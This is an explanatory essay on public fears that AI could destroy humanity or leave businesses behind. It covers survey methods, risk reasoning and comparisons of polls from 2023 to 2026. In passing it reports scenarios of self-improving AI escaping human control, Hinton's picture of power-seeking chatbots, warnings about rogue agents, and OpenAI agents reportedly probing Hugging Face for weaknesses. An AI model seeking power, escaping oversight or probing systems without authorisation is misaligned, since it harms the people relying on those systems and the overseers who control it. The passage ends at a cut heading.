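# Fear of AI destroying humanity and fear of falling behind in business: what people believe and what the evidence shows

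## What are the two fears, and what would make either one a misconception?

Two fears about artificial intelligence (AI) often appear together. One is that AI could destroy humanity, and the other is that a company that neglects AI will lose to competitors that use it. Within a few paragraphs of one article, Fortune (2023) moved from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's picture of chatbots seeking power to an IBM executive's advice that managers should start using AI or expect to lose out to managers who do. Each fear has critics who call it a misconception. Whether they are right depends on exactly what a fearful person believes, which the usual vocabulary makes harder to pin down.

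An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting subjugation by machines. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC11, divides the scenarios into those where a self-improving AI escapes human control and those where a rogue state or criminals use AI to cause a catastrophe. Either kind of scenario requires that AI systems become powerful enough, that safeguards fail, and that nobody can repair the damage afterwards.

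The *fear of falling behind* is the belief that a company will lose customers or profit, or go out of business, because competitors use AI sooner or better. For this to happen, competitors must adopt AI and gain something from it, and the slower company must be unable to catch up in time.

The phrase "existential threat" causes confusion because it doesn't specify whose existence is at stake. Journalists writing about AI safety usually mean humanity's. AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023) opened with the question of whether AI was an "existential threat to humanity", although the statement it was reporting used the plainer word "extinction". In business, an existential threat is one that could close a company. Writers on AI in business also use the language of survival. TechRound, a British business news site, for example, described embracing AI as "essential for survival", meaning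 the survival of firms. An executive who calls AI an existential threat may therefore mean that it could bankrupt the company, which is not an existential risk in the sense defined above.

### A statement and a slogan

The best-known expression of the fear for humanity is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. The signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic). Leaders of Meta had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The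 sentence gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so people who put the chance at 1% could sign it as readily as people who put it at 50%.

The fear of falling behind has its own one-liner, "AI will not replace you, but a person who uses AI will." The earliest documented uses date from 2017, five years before ChatGPT. *The Business of Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2017 article in the *Harvard Business Review* by the MIT researchers Brynjolfsson and McAfee, ends with the prediction that over the next decade "managers who use AI will replace those who don't". Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017* records that Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, made the same prediction about radiologists at a conference in Chicago on 27 November. In an interview with Book (2024), Langlotz said the line had begun as a tweet "back in 2017". He did not give the month, so his version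 may predate the article.

The radiology version spread first. A speaker for the Chinese Society of Radiology quoted it at an international meeting in 2021, according to the *Summary of the proceedings of the International Forum 2021*. After ChatGPT came out, people applied the slogan to work in general. In 2023 the economist Richard Baldwin told the World Economic Forum's Growth Summit that "somebody using AI" would take your job. Business Insider's *This phrase about AI not taking your job sounds smart* (2024) examined the many later variations of his remark. Lakhani (2023), a professor at Harvard Business School, used a version as the title of an opinion piece. Rob Thomas, IBM's chief commercial officer, repeated the managers' version almost word for word at a conference where IBM was launching a set of AI services (WRAL TechWire, 2023).

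All these versions are about people competing for jobs, not companies competing for customers. If every firm's staff take up AI at about the same pace, individual employees may win or lose while no firm gains on another. The bluntest version of the claim about companies, that businesses that neglect AI "will fall behind", is on the jacket of *Human + Machine*, by Daugherty and Wilson (2018), two leaders of the consulting firm Accenture. Brynjolfsson and McAfee made the claim too, and foresaw "numerous extinctions" alongside new products and organizational forms. In the same article, though, they pointed out that companies can rent the necessary algorithms and hardware, and that competition between suppliers keeps pushing prices down, which helps latecomers as much as pioneers. In their view, management's ability to rethink how the work gets done separates winners from losers. If they are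 right, a company could buy a great deal of AI and still fall behind.

Whether neglecting AI is the greater danger depends on what it is compared with. TechRound reported a survey by Vistra, a business-services company, in which executives saw falling behind as a greater threat than adopting AI too quickly. Jim Lee, a Vistra executive, explained that businesses fear AI's risks but "fear being left behind even more". Those risks were matters such as data security and regulatory compliance. The executives expressed no view about extinction, so their answers cannot show that it is the smaller worry.

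### Three kinds of misconception

The simplest kind of misconception is a false belief about AI or about business. In 2016, for example, Hinton told a *New Yorker* writer it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would do better than radiologists, and he recommended that hospitals stop training new ones. *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* (Langlotz, 2019) gave a reason to doubt this. Researchers had tested AI on one disease or a handful, while a comprehensive catalogue of radiology lists nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and observations, many of them rare. The profession still existed when the five years were up. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, a task-by-task model published in December 2025, projected that AI was unlikely to reduce the number of radiology jobs in the following five years, because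 growth in the number of scans would probably offset the gains in productivity. Most areas already had too few radiologists.

We should be careful about how much we take a failed forecast to refute. In 1957 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years. Brynjolfsson and McAfee recall that it took forty, so Simon was wrong only about the date. An error about one job also doesn't settle a larger question. In the same editorial, Langlotz went on to dismiss as "fanciful" the idea of an artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) destined to replace us. The number of working radiologists is poor evidence for that dismissal, just as Hinton's mistake about radiologists is poor evidence against the statement he signed in 2023.

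People can also be wrong about what other people think. The Center for AI Safety said the *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously. A few weeks later, a *Washington Post* article traced the worry to "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". A reader who concluded that only fringe figures shared the worry would have been wrong, as the list of signatories shows. But it would also be a mistake to read the list as proof that experts agree, because it doesn't show how many declined to sign or were never asked. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, called the idea of AI gravely threatening humanity "preposterously ridiculous", according to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023).

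Finally, a misconception may lie in the reasoning that connects two beliefs, even when each is reasonable alone. The important case here is the unsupported belief that if one fear is right, the other must be wrong. One fear is about a company's position relative to its rivals, and the other is about humanity's survival. AI could be both decisive in business and dangerous to everyone, and both are more plausible if the technology is very powerful. It could also prove too weak to be either. Erik Brynjolfsson co-wrote the managers' slogan in 2017 and signed the *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023 without contradicting himself.

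It is also a mistake to judge whether a belief is true by who profits from it. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms", by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. They may be right, but extinction could still be a real possibility. The same reasoning applies to the fear of falling behind. IBM sells AI services, and Langlotz disclosed stock options from four companies for advisory work. Those interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they do not show that the slogan is false.

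### Severity, probability and timing

In *Big bang, low bar*, written partly in reply to the *Nature* editorial, the philosopher Price (2024) sets out the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price uses commercial aviation for comparison. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, it has roughly one accident per 10 million flights. Price offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people might accept from a technology that could wipe out humanity. The limit is so low because even a one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected loss of 800 lives.

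Fear of extinction would therefore be a misconception if the probability were too low to matter even for so large a loss, or if the fearful person mistook a remote chance for a probable one, but not merely because extinction is unlikely.

A well-known objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are high enough, anyone could block any project by alleging a large enough disaster. Price accepts the point in general but denies that it applies here, because the probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That reply depends on the quality of the estimates. Price concedes that they are rough and rest on expert judgement, and the Associated Press article on ABC11 found no consensus on how likely the various scenarios are. Price's rule is therefore a good argument for investigating the risk but a much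 weaker one for any particular level of alarm. It also applies less strongly to the fear of falling behind, where the possible loss is limited and a company can weigh it against the harm of adopting AI badly.

A risk's severity and probability are both distinct from its timing. "Existential" describes how bad an outcome would be and "near-term" describes how soon it might come, so a risk can be both, although commentators often contrast the two. AI-assisted fraud is near-term and limited in severity. The slow decline of an occupation over forty years would also be limited, but distant. A catastrophe could be existential and close at hand. In a 2023 poll that Taylor reported, 8% of chief executives thought AI could destroy humanity in as little as five years, and in September 2026 Amodei warned of dangers six months to a year away. Whether they are right is a separate question.

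The harms that critics usually contrast with existential risk are better called *immediate harms*, meaning those AI already causes or is close to causing, such as job loss, bias, fraud and misinformation. A person can care about both these and extinction. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, named misuse and misinformation as immediate risks in the press release that announced the *Statement on AI Risk*. Price adds that the two are connected in practice, because decisions about a technology now can narrow the choices available later. The *distraction hypothesis* is that talk of existential risk reduces concern about immediate harms or action on them. Only evidence about human attention can settle it.

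### How to read a survey about AI

Most evidence about how common these fears are comes from surveys, which vary greatly in quality. The main thing to check is how respondents were recruited. In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for example because the pollster draws addresses at random. A volunteer panel consists of people who signed up to answer questions, often for small rewards. Pollsters can weight a panel to match the population in age, sex and education, but they cannot easily correct for traits they never measured, which may well include an unusual interest in technology.

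For a simple random sample, the *margin of error* shows how far chance alone is likely to move a result. At the usual 95% level it is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share giving an answer and $n$ the number of respondents. With 1,000 respondents and a share of 50% this comes to about 3 percentage points either way. Halving it takes four times as many people.

In the poll that Taylor reported, 42% of 119 chief executives at an invitation-only summit at Yale said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 9 points, so the true figure might be anywhere from 33% to 51%. But the summit's guests were not a random sample, and no formula can measure how closely they resemble chief executives in general. The headline, "Almost half of CEOs", suggests a broader finding than the poll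 supports.

Small gaps need the same caution. TechRound reported that executives in Vistra's survey worried more about AI than about the economy, but the figures were 50% and 48%. TechRound gave no sample size, and even in a random sample of 1,000, a two-point gap would usually be within the range of chance.

A *sponsored survey* is one paid for by a company that sells AI products or advice on AI. The company benefits if customers believe their rivals are quickly getting ahead, and it decides which questions to ask and which results to publicize. The numbers may still be accurate, but a reader should want to see the full questionnaire and sampling method before relying on them.

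Wording also affects answers. *Framing* means presenting a subject so that one aspect, such as danger or competition, stands out. The Yale question was about AI's "potential" to destroy humanity. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could honestly say yes to that, but would say no and be counted as unworried if asked whether AI *will* destroy humanity.

Agreement with a statement is also different from *salience*, the weight people give an issue when they rank their concerns or decide how to vote. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. That figure could include both people who think about the threat every day and people who had not thought about it until the pollster asked.

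## How many people think AI could end humanity?

Results vary widely between recent polls. At the low end, 9% of people in a British survey by the research group Rethink Priorities named AI unprompted as a threat. At the high end, 73% of Americans in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Much of this gap comes from what the pollsters asked and how they grouped the answers. When asked whether AI is likely to wipe out humanity, between about a quarter and a half of Americans say yes, and many more accept that it could happen.

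### Where the 63% figure came from

In an online poll of 2,064 American adults, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The London firm Public First ran the poll for the news organization Politico on 13–15 September 2026. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The article rounded the total up to "about two-thirds", so news sites reported the same result as both 63% and two-thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). The remaining 15% gave some other answer or no answer.

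An editor could truthfully report from these data that 17%, 37% or 63% of Americans see a risk, depending on whether the count includes only "almost certain" answers, adds "significant" ones, or adds "moderate" ones too. Much of the 63% comes from people who chose "moderate". Some of them may have considered the risk and judged it moderate, while others may have picked the middle of the scale because they weren't sure.

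Public First asked people to judge the size of a risk, but the Common Dreams headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported the result as fear, and Landymore's headline reported it as terror. Many drivers would call the risk of a road accident moderate without being terrified of driving.

### The main polls compared

The polling firm YouGov began asking Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. In June 2025, 43% were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2025). YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that seven weeks later, only 16% picked AI from a list of possible causes of extinction. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll that October, 53% said AI was likely to destroy humanity. In a poll of registered voters by the American magazine The Argument, 27% said extinction because of AI was likely (*25% of voters think AI could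 end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

| Poll | Date | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Public First for Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
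| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Americans | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% likely |
| YouGov | 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 US adult citizens | Concern about, and likelihood of, AI ending the human race | 46% concerned, 44% at least somewhat likely |
| YouGov | 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 US adult citizens | Concern about AI "causing the end of the human race" | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
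| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Likelihood that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 US adult citizens | Up to three choices from a list of causes "most likely to cause human extinction" | 16% chose AI |

These figures measure different things, so averaging them would make no sense. Working out which differences between the questions matter is more useful, and YouGov has published an unusually frank account of its attempt to do that.

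### How YouGov rewrote its question

In early April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). Before that question, YouGov had asked them how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence and whether they supported a six-month pause on some AI development. The pause question quoted an open letter in which technology leaders warned of "profound risks to society and humanity".

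This design may have biased the answers, because people had just read a warning from experts and the last question assumed that AI could end humanity. After feedback from journalists and social media users, YouGov ran a new poll a few days later. It dropped the question about intelligence, moved the one about a pause later, and began by asking how likely humanity was to end from any cause. AI was one of nine possible causes listed. YouGov also asked how likely AI was to end humanity before asking about concern, and skipped the concern question for the 10% who called such an end impossible.

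This time 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, for the same total of 46%. So the alarming lead-in was probably not the only reason for the original figure. But YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects may have cancelled out. Removing the experts' warning could have lowered concern, while opening with questions about the end of humanity could have raised it.

To isolate the effect of wording, YouGov gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the question about a pause. One group saw only the question, another also saw the open letter's warning, and a third saw both the warning and its critics' reply. Support was 57%, 61% and 60% respectively, and YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. But with only about 333 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of about 7 points, so the experiment would have missed a smaller effect.

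The identically worded version with the warning had also drawn 69% support in the earlier poll, which YouGov ran shortly after the letter came out. That was 8 points more than in the new poll. The news that week, or the other questions in the poll, may have mattered more than the question's wording.

### Concern, likelihood and time

The question "How concerned are you that AI will end humanity?" is ambiguous. Some people answer based on how likely they think it is, while others consider only how bad it would be and say "very concerned" even if they think it's very unlikely. We might therefore expect questions about concern to produce much higher numbers than questions about likelihood.

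In YouGov's redesigned poll, 46% were concerned about AI ending humanity and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. For an "act of God", 62% thought it likely but only 42% were concerned, perhaps because some believers expect God to end the world and do not dread it. Of the nine possible causes, AI ranked fifth for concern, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%), but seventh for likelihood.

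Polls that ask how likely the outcome is also differ widely. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% called it likely, almost double the 27% in The Argument's poll. The polls were more than seven months apart, and The Argument surveyed only registered voters. People may also take "destroying humanity" to include outcomes short of extinction, such as the collapse of civilization. Only a poll that varied these differences one at a time could show how much each contributed.

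The time frame is another source of confusion. In April 2023, 18% of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end from any cause within ten years, and 51% thought so within a thousand years. If a question has no deadline, people have to choose their own, so two people who agree about AI can answer differently because one is thinking of 2035 and the other of 3000. Rethink Priorities (2023) addressed this by asking separately about extinction within 10 years and within 50 in a poll of 2,444 American adults on 14 April 2023.

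The difference between "could" and "will" matters here, as it does in the Yale poll of chief executives, which asked about AI's "potential" to destroy humanity. Quinnipiac's wording was very easy to agree with because it asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten" humanity's survival. People could agree with that even if they expected humanity to survive.

Quinnipiac also got an answer from nearly everybody, with 73% concerned and 25% not. More people are undecided in YouGov's polls. When YouGov asked whether a technology of any kind would end the human race, 41% were concerned, 45% were not, and 14% took neither side. Without that 14%, the concerned share rises to 48%. Undecided respondents can therefore account for several points of the gap between the two pollsters, but nowhere near all of it.

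### AI alone or among other dangers

YouGov's figure was 43% in June 2025 and 16% that August. The firm drew both samples from its volunteer panel, and public opinion is unlikely to have shifted that far in seven weeks. In June, YouGov asked about AI by itself. In August, it let people choose up to three causes of extinction from a list, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% an asteroid. Someone quite worried about AI could easily have chosen three other causes.

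A limit like this can mislead us about which groups are worried. In the August poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so Democrats had fewer choices left. When Public First asked about AI directly a year later, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's.

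Unprompted questions give even lower figures, such as the 9% in Britain, because people name only dangers that come to mind. The answers largely reflect what the public already thinks about, so they are a poor guide to what people would say after considering AI for a moment.

Naming a danger can create concern. In YouGov's redesigned poll, 43% of people were concerned about the end of the human race before the poll mentioned any cause. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it and 46% about AI doing so. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, since anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also be concerned that humanity will end. YouGov attributed the pattern to the *conjunction fallacy*, people's tendency to find a specific event more plausible than the broader event that includes it.

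The same effect may also appear in the question about technology of any kind, which appears to come from YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 adult citizens in February and March 2026. On that question, 41% were concerned about "a technology", slightly fewer than the 43% concerned about AI alone the previous June. The gap could be chance, but more people should have been concerned about the broader category, since it includes AI.

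### Who worries, and about what

Ignorance of AI does not seem to explain the worry. In April 2023, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In a late 2024 YouGov survey reported by the marketing site MarketingProfs, 49% of respondents who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all respondents. People who had worked in the technology industry were about as concerned about a technology ending humanity as everyone else (43% and 41%).

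That doesn't mean learning about AI makes people afraid of it, because these people rated their own knowledge and some of the apparent effect of knowledge may be an effect of being young. In August 2025, 34% of adults under 30 said they understood what AI is "a great deal", compared with 5% of people aged 65 and over. Young adults were also more worried in April 2023, when 60% of those under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over.

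Younger people's concern extends beyond AI. In the same poll, 62% of the under-30s were concerned about humanity ending from any cause, compared with 29% of the oldest group. The age gap was about as large for climate change, asteroids and alien invasion as it was for AI. Young and old were equally concerned about nuclear weapons and world war.

People often worry more about human misuse of AI than about AI acting on its own. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned them more, 52% of Americans said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents (systems that act without step-by-step human direction). "Harm to humanity" is much broader than extinction, so we can't use these answers to divide up the 73%. People who chose human misuse may also worry about AI acting alone. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models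 harming people on their own initiative.

### Has the fear grown since 2023?

Pollsters can only show a trend by asking the same question repeatedly. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare, and that most surveys provide only a snapshot. The two recurring YouGov surveys it recommends are about automation of jobs and whether robots will surpass human intelligence. YouGov's question about concern is the closest thing to a continuous record of views on extinction.

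Overall concern was 46% in April 2023. It was 43% when YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,989 adults on 20 November that year, and 36% in the survey of late November and early December 2024. It was 37% in March 2025 and had returned to 43% by the end of June. Concern therefore fell for a year and a half and then recovered, rather than climbing steadily after ChatGPT appeared. The direction of the trend depends on the starting date, because the June 2025 figure was well above that of December 2024 but slightly below that of April 2023.

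Some of these movements could be noise. If two independent polls have margins of error $m_1$ and $m_2$, the margin for the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{m_1^2+m_2^2}$$

YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for its June 2025 poll. If the March poll had the same margin, chance could account for a change of up to about 5.7 points, and the rise of 6 points only just exceeds that. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 10-point fall between April 2023 and December 2024.

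The clearest recent change is that liberals have become much more worried than conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows concern among liberals rising from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

These figures leave out moderates, so we can only roughly estimate the national total. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, a 19-point rise among them adds about 5 points to the overall figure. If nobody else changed their mind, concern would have risen from 43% in November 2023 to around 48%, close to its April 2023 level. Any larger national rise would have to come from moderates.

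Other September polls show a political divide, though its size varies. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. That question covers every kind of risk, including job losses and fraud. Public First found a gap of only 10 points between Harris and Trump voters on the destruction of humanity, and Landymore reports that the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain.

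### Did the warnings of September 2026 change minds?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in the second week of September 2026 and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". He claimed that the people building the technology sincerely believed it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%. The Center for AI Safety reported the estimate in its September newsletter, *AISN #81*, and noted that Hubinger considered current models low-risk. Around the same time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it.

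Hubinger's estimate shows how much the form of a question matters. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 15% would probably tell The Argument that it was unlikely, but could also tell Public First that the risk was significant and Quinnipiac that they were very concerned, without contradicting themselves.

In Public First's poll, about half of Americans said AI leaders believed their own warnings, while 26% said the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Landymore concluded that the public was broadly "buying" the message, which somewhat overstates a result of about half. Only 24% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. A person can believe that an executive is sincerely afraid of a technology and still not trust that executive to control it, which is close to what Coxon was alleging.

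It is harder to establish whether the warnings made more people fear extinction. Public First began its survey within days of them, so its 63% describes opinion afterwards, and there is no August figure to compare it with. The Argument's 27% from early June is not comparable because it counted people who thought extinction likely, while Public First's total included everyone who saw a moderate risk. YouGov's comparison of liberals and conservatives uses a consistent question, but it compares September 2026 with 2023, so it cannot isolate the effect of one month.

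Quinnipiac does have earlier figures for a different question. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the March figure was up 11 points from the previous April. The September warnings evidently didn't make Americans gloomier about AI in their daily lives. They could still have made them more afraid of extinction, because someone may find AI useful at work and still think it could eventually kill everyone.

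There are some signs that more general worry did increase. YouGov described American concerns as "rising quickly" after its poll of 18–21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain after the week's warnings. But there was other alarming news besides the resignations and essays. Quinnipiac presented its results against a background of warnings about rogue AI agents. On the day The Express Tribune published the Politico poll, it also reported that OpenAI agents had probed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack. A jump in fear that month could have come from the hacking story as easily as from Coxon or Hubinger.

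## Do people who fear catastrophe treat it as urgent?

Most people who fear catastrophe don't treat it as urgent, at least when they have to choose between issues. In the poll in which 27% of American voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. The Argument reported that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high.

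That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI as a top issue, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. The other 4% who ranked AI highly came from the 73% who did not call extinction likely, or between 5% and 6% of that group. These figures are rough because of rounding, but thinking that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make a voter barely more likely to rank it as a top issue. Most voters who ranked AI highly presumably had other reasons.

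The poll's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far, because a voter who ranked AI third would count as not caring. The low ranking is probably real, though. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters picked AI from a list of 16 issues as the biggest facing the country, and another 3% picked it as the second biggest.

### Why so few voters rank it highly

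The explanation with the most direct evidence is that daily costs take priority over AI. Cost of living was one of the two biggest issues for 46% of Echelon's voters, and jobs and the economy for 23%, so these two took up about a third of the choices voters could make. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to name, without a list, the one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about. While 29% named economic matters, fewer than 4% named AI, too few for it to appear in the published results.

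Many more people name AI when they can choose several issues. In an October AP-NORC Center poll of 1,119 adults, 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 84% for the cost of living, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Much of the difference between 35% and 4% probably comes from the number of choices allowed, although the wording also differed and the September warnings came between the two polls. The limit on choices can't fully explain the 4%, though, since about two thirds of people left AI out even when they could name several issues.

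Another possibility is that extinction seems distant. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI's effects in their own lives. They had some indirect evidence. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Two industries are limited evidence, and manufacturing had been losing jobs to machines long before AI.

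Data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, provide a better test. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026) covers two surveys of a probability sample of American adults, one in February and March and the other in June and July. Each had roughly 1,300 respondents, 1,241 of whom took part in both. Opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country barely moved, from 42% to about 40%. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, observed that AI faces a test of public acceptance when it takes up a physical location.

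This evidence is consistent with the idea that people worry less about distant threats, but none of it is about extinction. A proper test would ask the same people when they expect extinction and how they rank AI against other concerns, because someone who expects it in three centuries can reasonably rank grocery prices higher.

The evidence that people feel powerless is mostly anecdotal. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, recalled that voters were not angry about any one thing AI had done but felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". There is firmer evidence that voters see little difference between the parties on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of adults told AP-NORC in September that neither party could be trusted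 to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. A voter who fears AI but thinks both parties would handle it equally badly has no reason to vote on it. AI could therefore matter to such voters without affecting their votes, but whether this explains the quarter of voters in The Argument's poll is conjecture.

Finally, people may answer without much conviction, since telling a pollster that extinction is likely commits them to nothing. If they were answering almost at random, they would often contradict themselves when asked again. Annenberg checked this by correlating each person's answers in the two surveys (a correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to others, and 0 that the earlier answer did not help predict the later one). The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.66 for how often people used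 AI, a factual question about their own behavior. People's general opinions of AI are therefore about as steady as their reports of using it. However, Annenberg did not ask about extinction, and beliefs about something so remote could well be less stable.

### Jobs, recession and unrest

Fears about work are more common than the belief that extinction is likely. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 70% of Americans said advances in AI were likely to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025, while 7% expected an increase. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on jobs over the next ten years and 12% expected a positive one.

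The British public is also gloomy. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports an April survey of 2,000 British adults, in which 57% thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it created and lead to widespread unemployment. Some 22% of the public, and a third of university students, thought jobs would disappear fast enough to cause civil unrest. Asked what would happen if AI caused widespread job losses, half the public expected more damage than in an ordinary recession, because better AI would take still more jobs before people who had lost theirs could recover. The opening summary of the results leaves out the condition in that question.

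People are much less worried about their own jobs. In Britain, 69% of workers were worried about the economic impact of AI job losses, but only 38% were worried about AI replacing them personally, and 55% were not. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, and 69% were not. A year earlier, 21% were concerned.

Annenberg's equivalent figure, 29%, is almost identical to Quinnipiac's, but it is a share of all adults, 30% of whom were not working. Among those with jobs, about 41% were worried, which is closer to the British result. Annenberg also asked about losing a job *or* having hours cut, which more people can imagine than their whole occupation becoming obsolete.

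People can worry more about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves and be right on both counts. If AI put one worker in ten out of a job, unemployment would be severe, but nine in ten would still be right to think their jobs were safe. Still, there are signs of some wishful thinking. In the King's College London survey, 60% thought AI had damaged other people's ability to think, and only 27% thought it had damaged their own. Triantoro suspected something similar about work, commenting that people find it easier to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it.

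People who expect mass unemployment can stay calm by assuming that others will lose their jobs. Extinction would kill everyone, so people who expect it can stay calm only by placing it far in the future or by not thinking about it much. This is a reason to take seriously the idea that they stay calm because extinction seems distant, even though there is little direct evidence for it.

### Fear of people and fear of machines

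The kind of catastrophe people have in mind may also affect how urgent it feels. In a September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of Americans said human misuse of AI concerned them more than autonomous agents did, while 33% said the reverse. Because the question offered a choice between the two, a person who finds misuse only slightly more worrying gives the same answer as one who thinks autonomous AI is science fiction. The result therefore can't establish the conclusion Brian O'Neill, a Quinnipiac computer scientist, drew from it, that Americans were "much more worried" about human misuse.

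Many of those who chose misuse must also care about keeping AI under control. In the AP-NORC poll, taken the same week, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). If 80% want that and 52% worry more about misuse, at least 32% of the population must be in both groups. Some of them may have understood "human control" loosely, as a matter of who owns the technology.

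People who worry more about misuse may still be worrying about catastrophe. A terrorist could use AI to start a pandemic that causes an existential catastrophe, while an AI agent acting on its own might only empty a bank account. Misuse may feel more pressing because fraud and fake videos are already familiar. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 28% of Americans said they had shared a video and later learned that AI had generated it.

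### Using AI while fearing it

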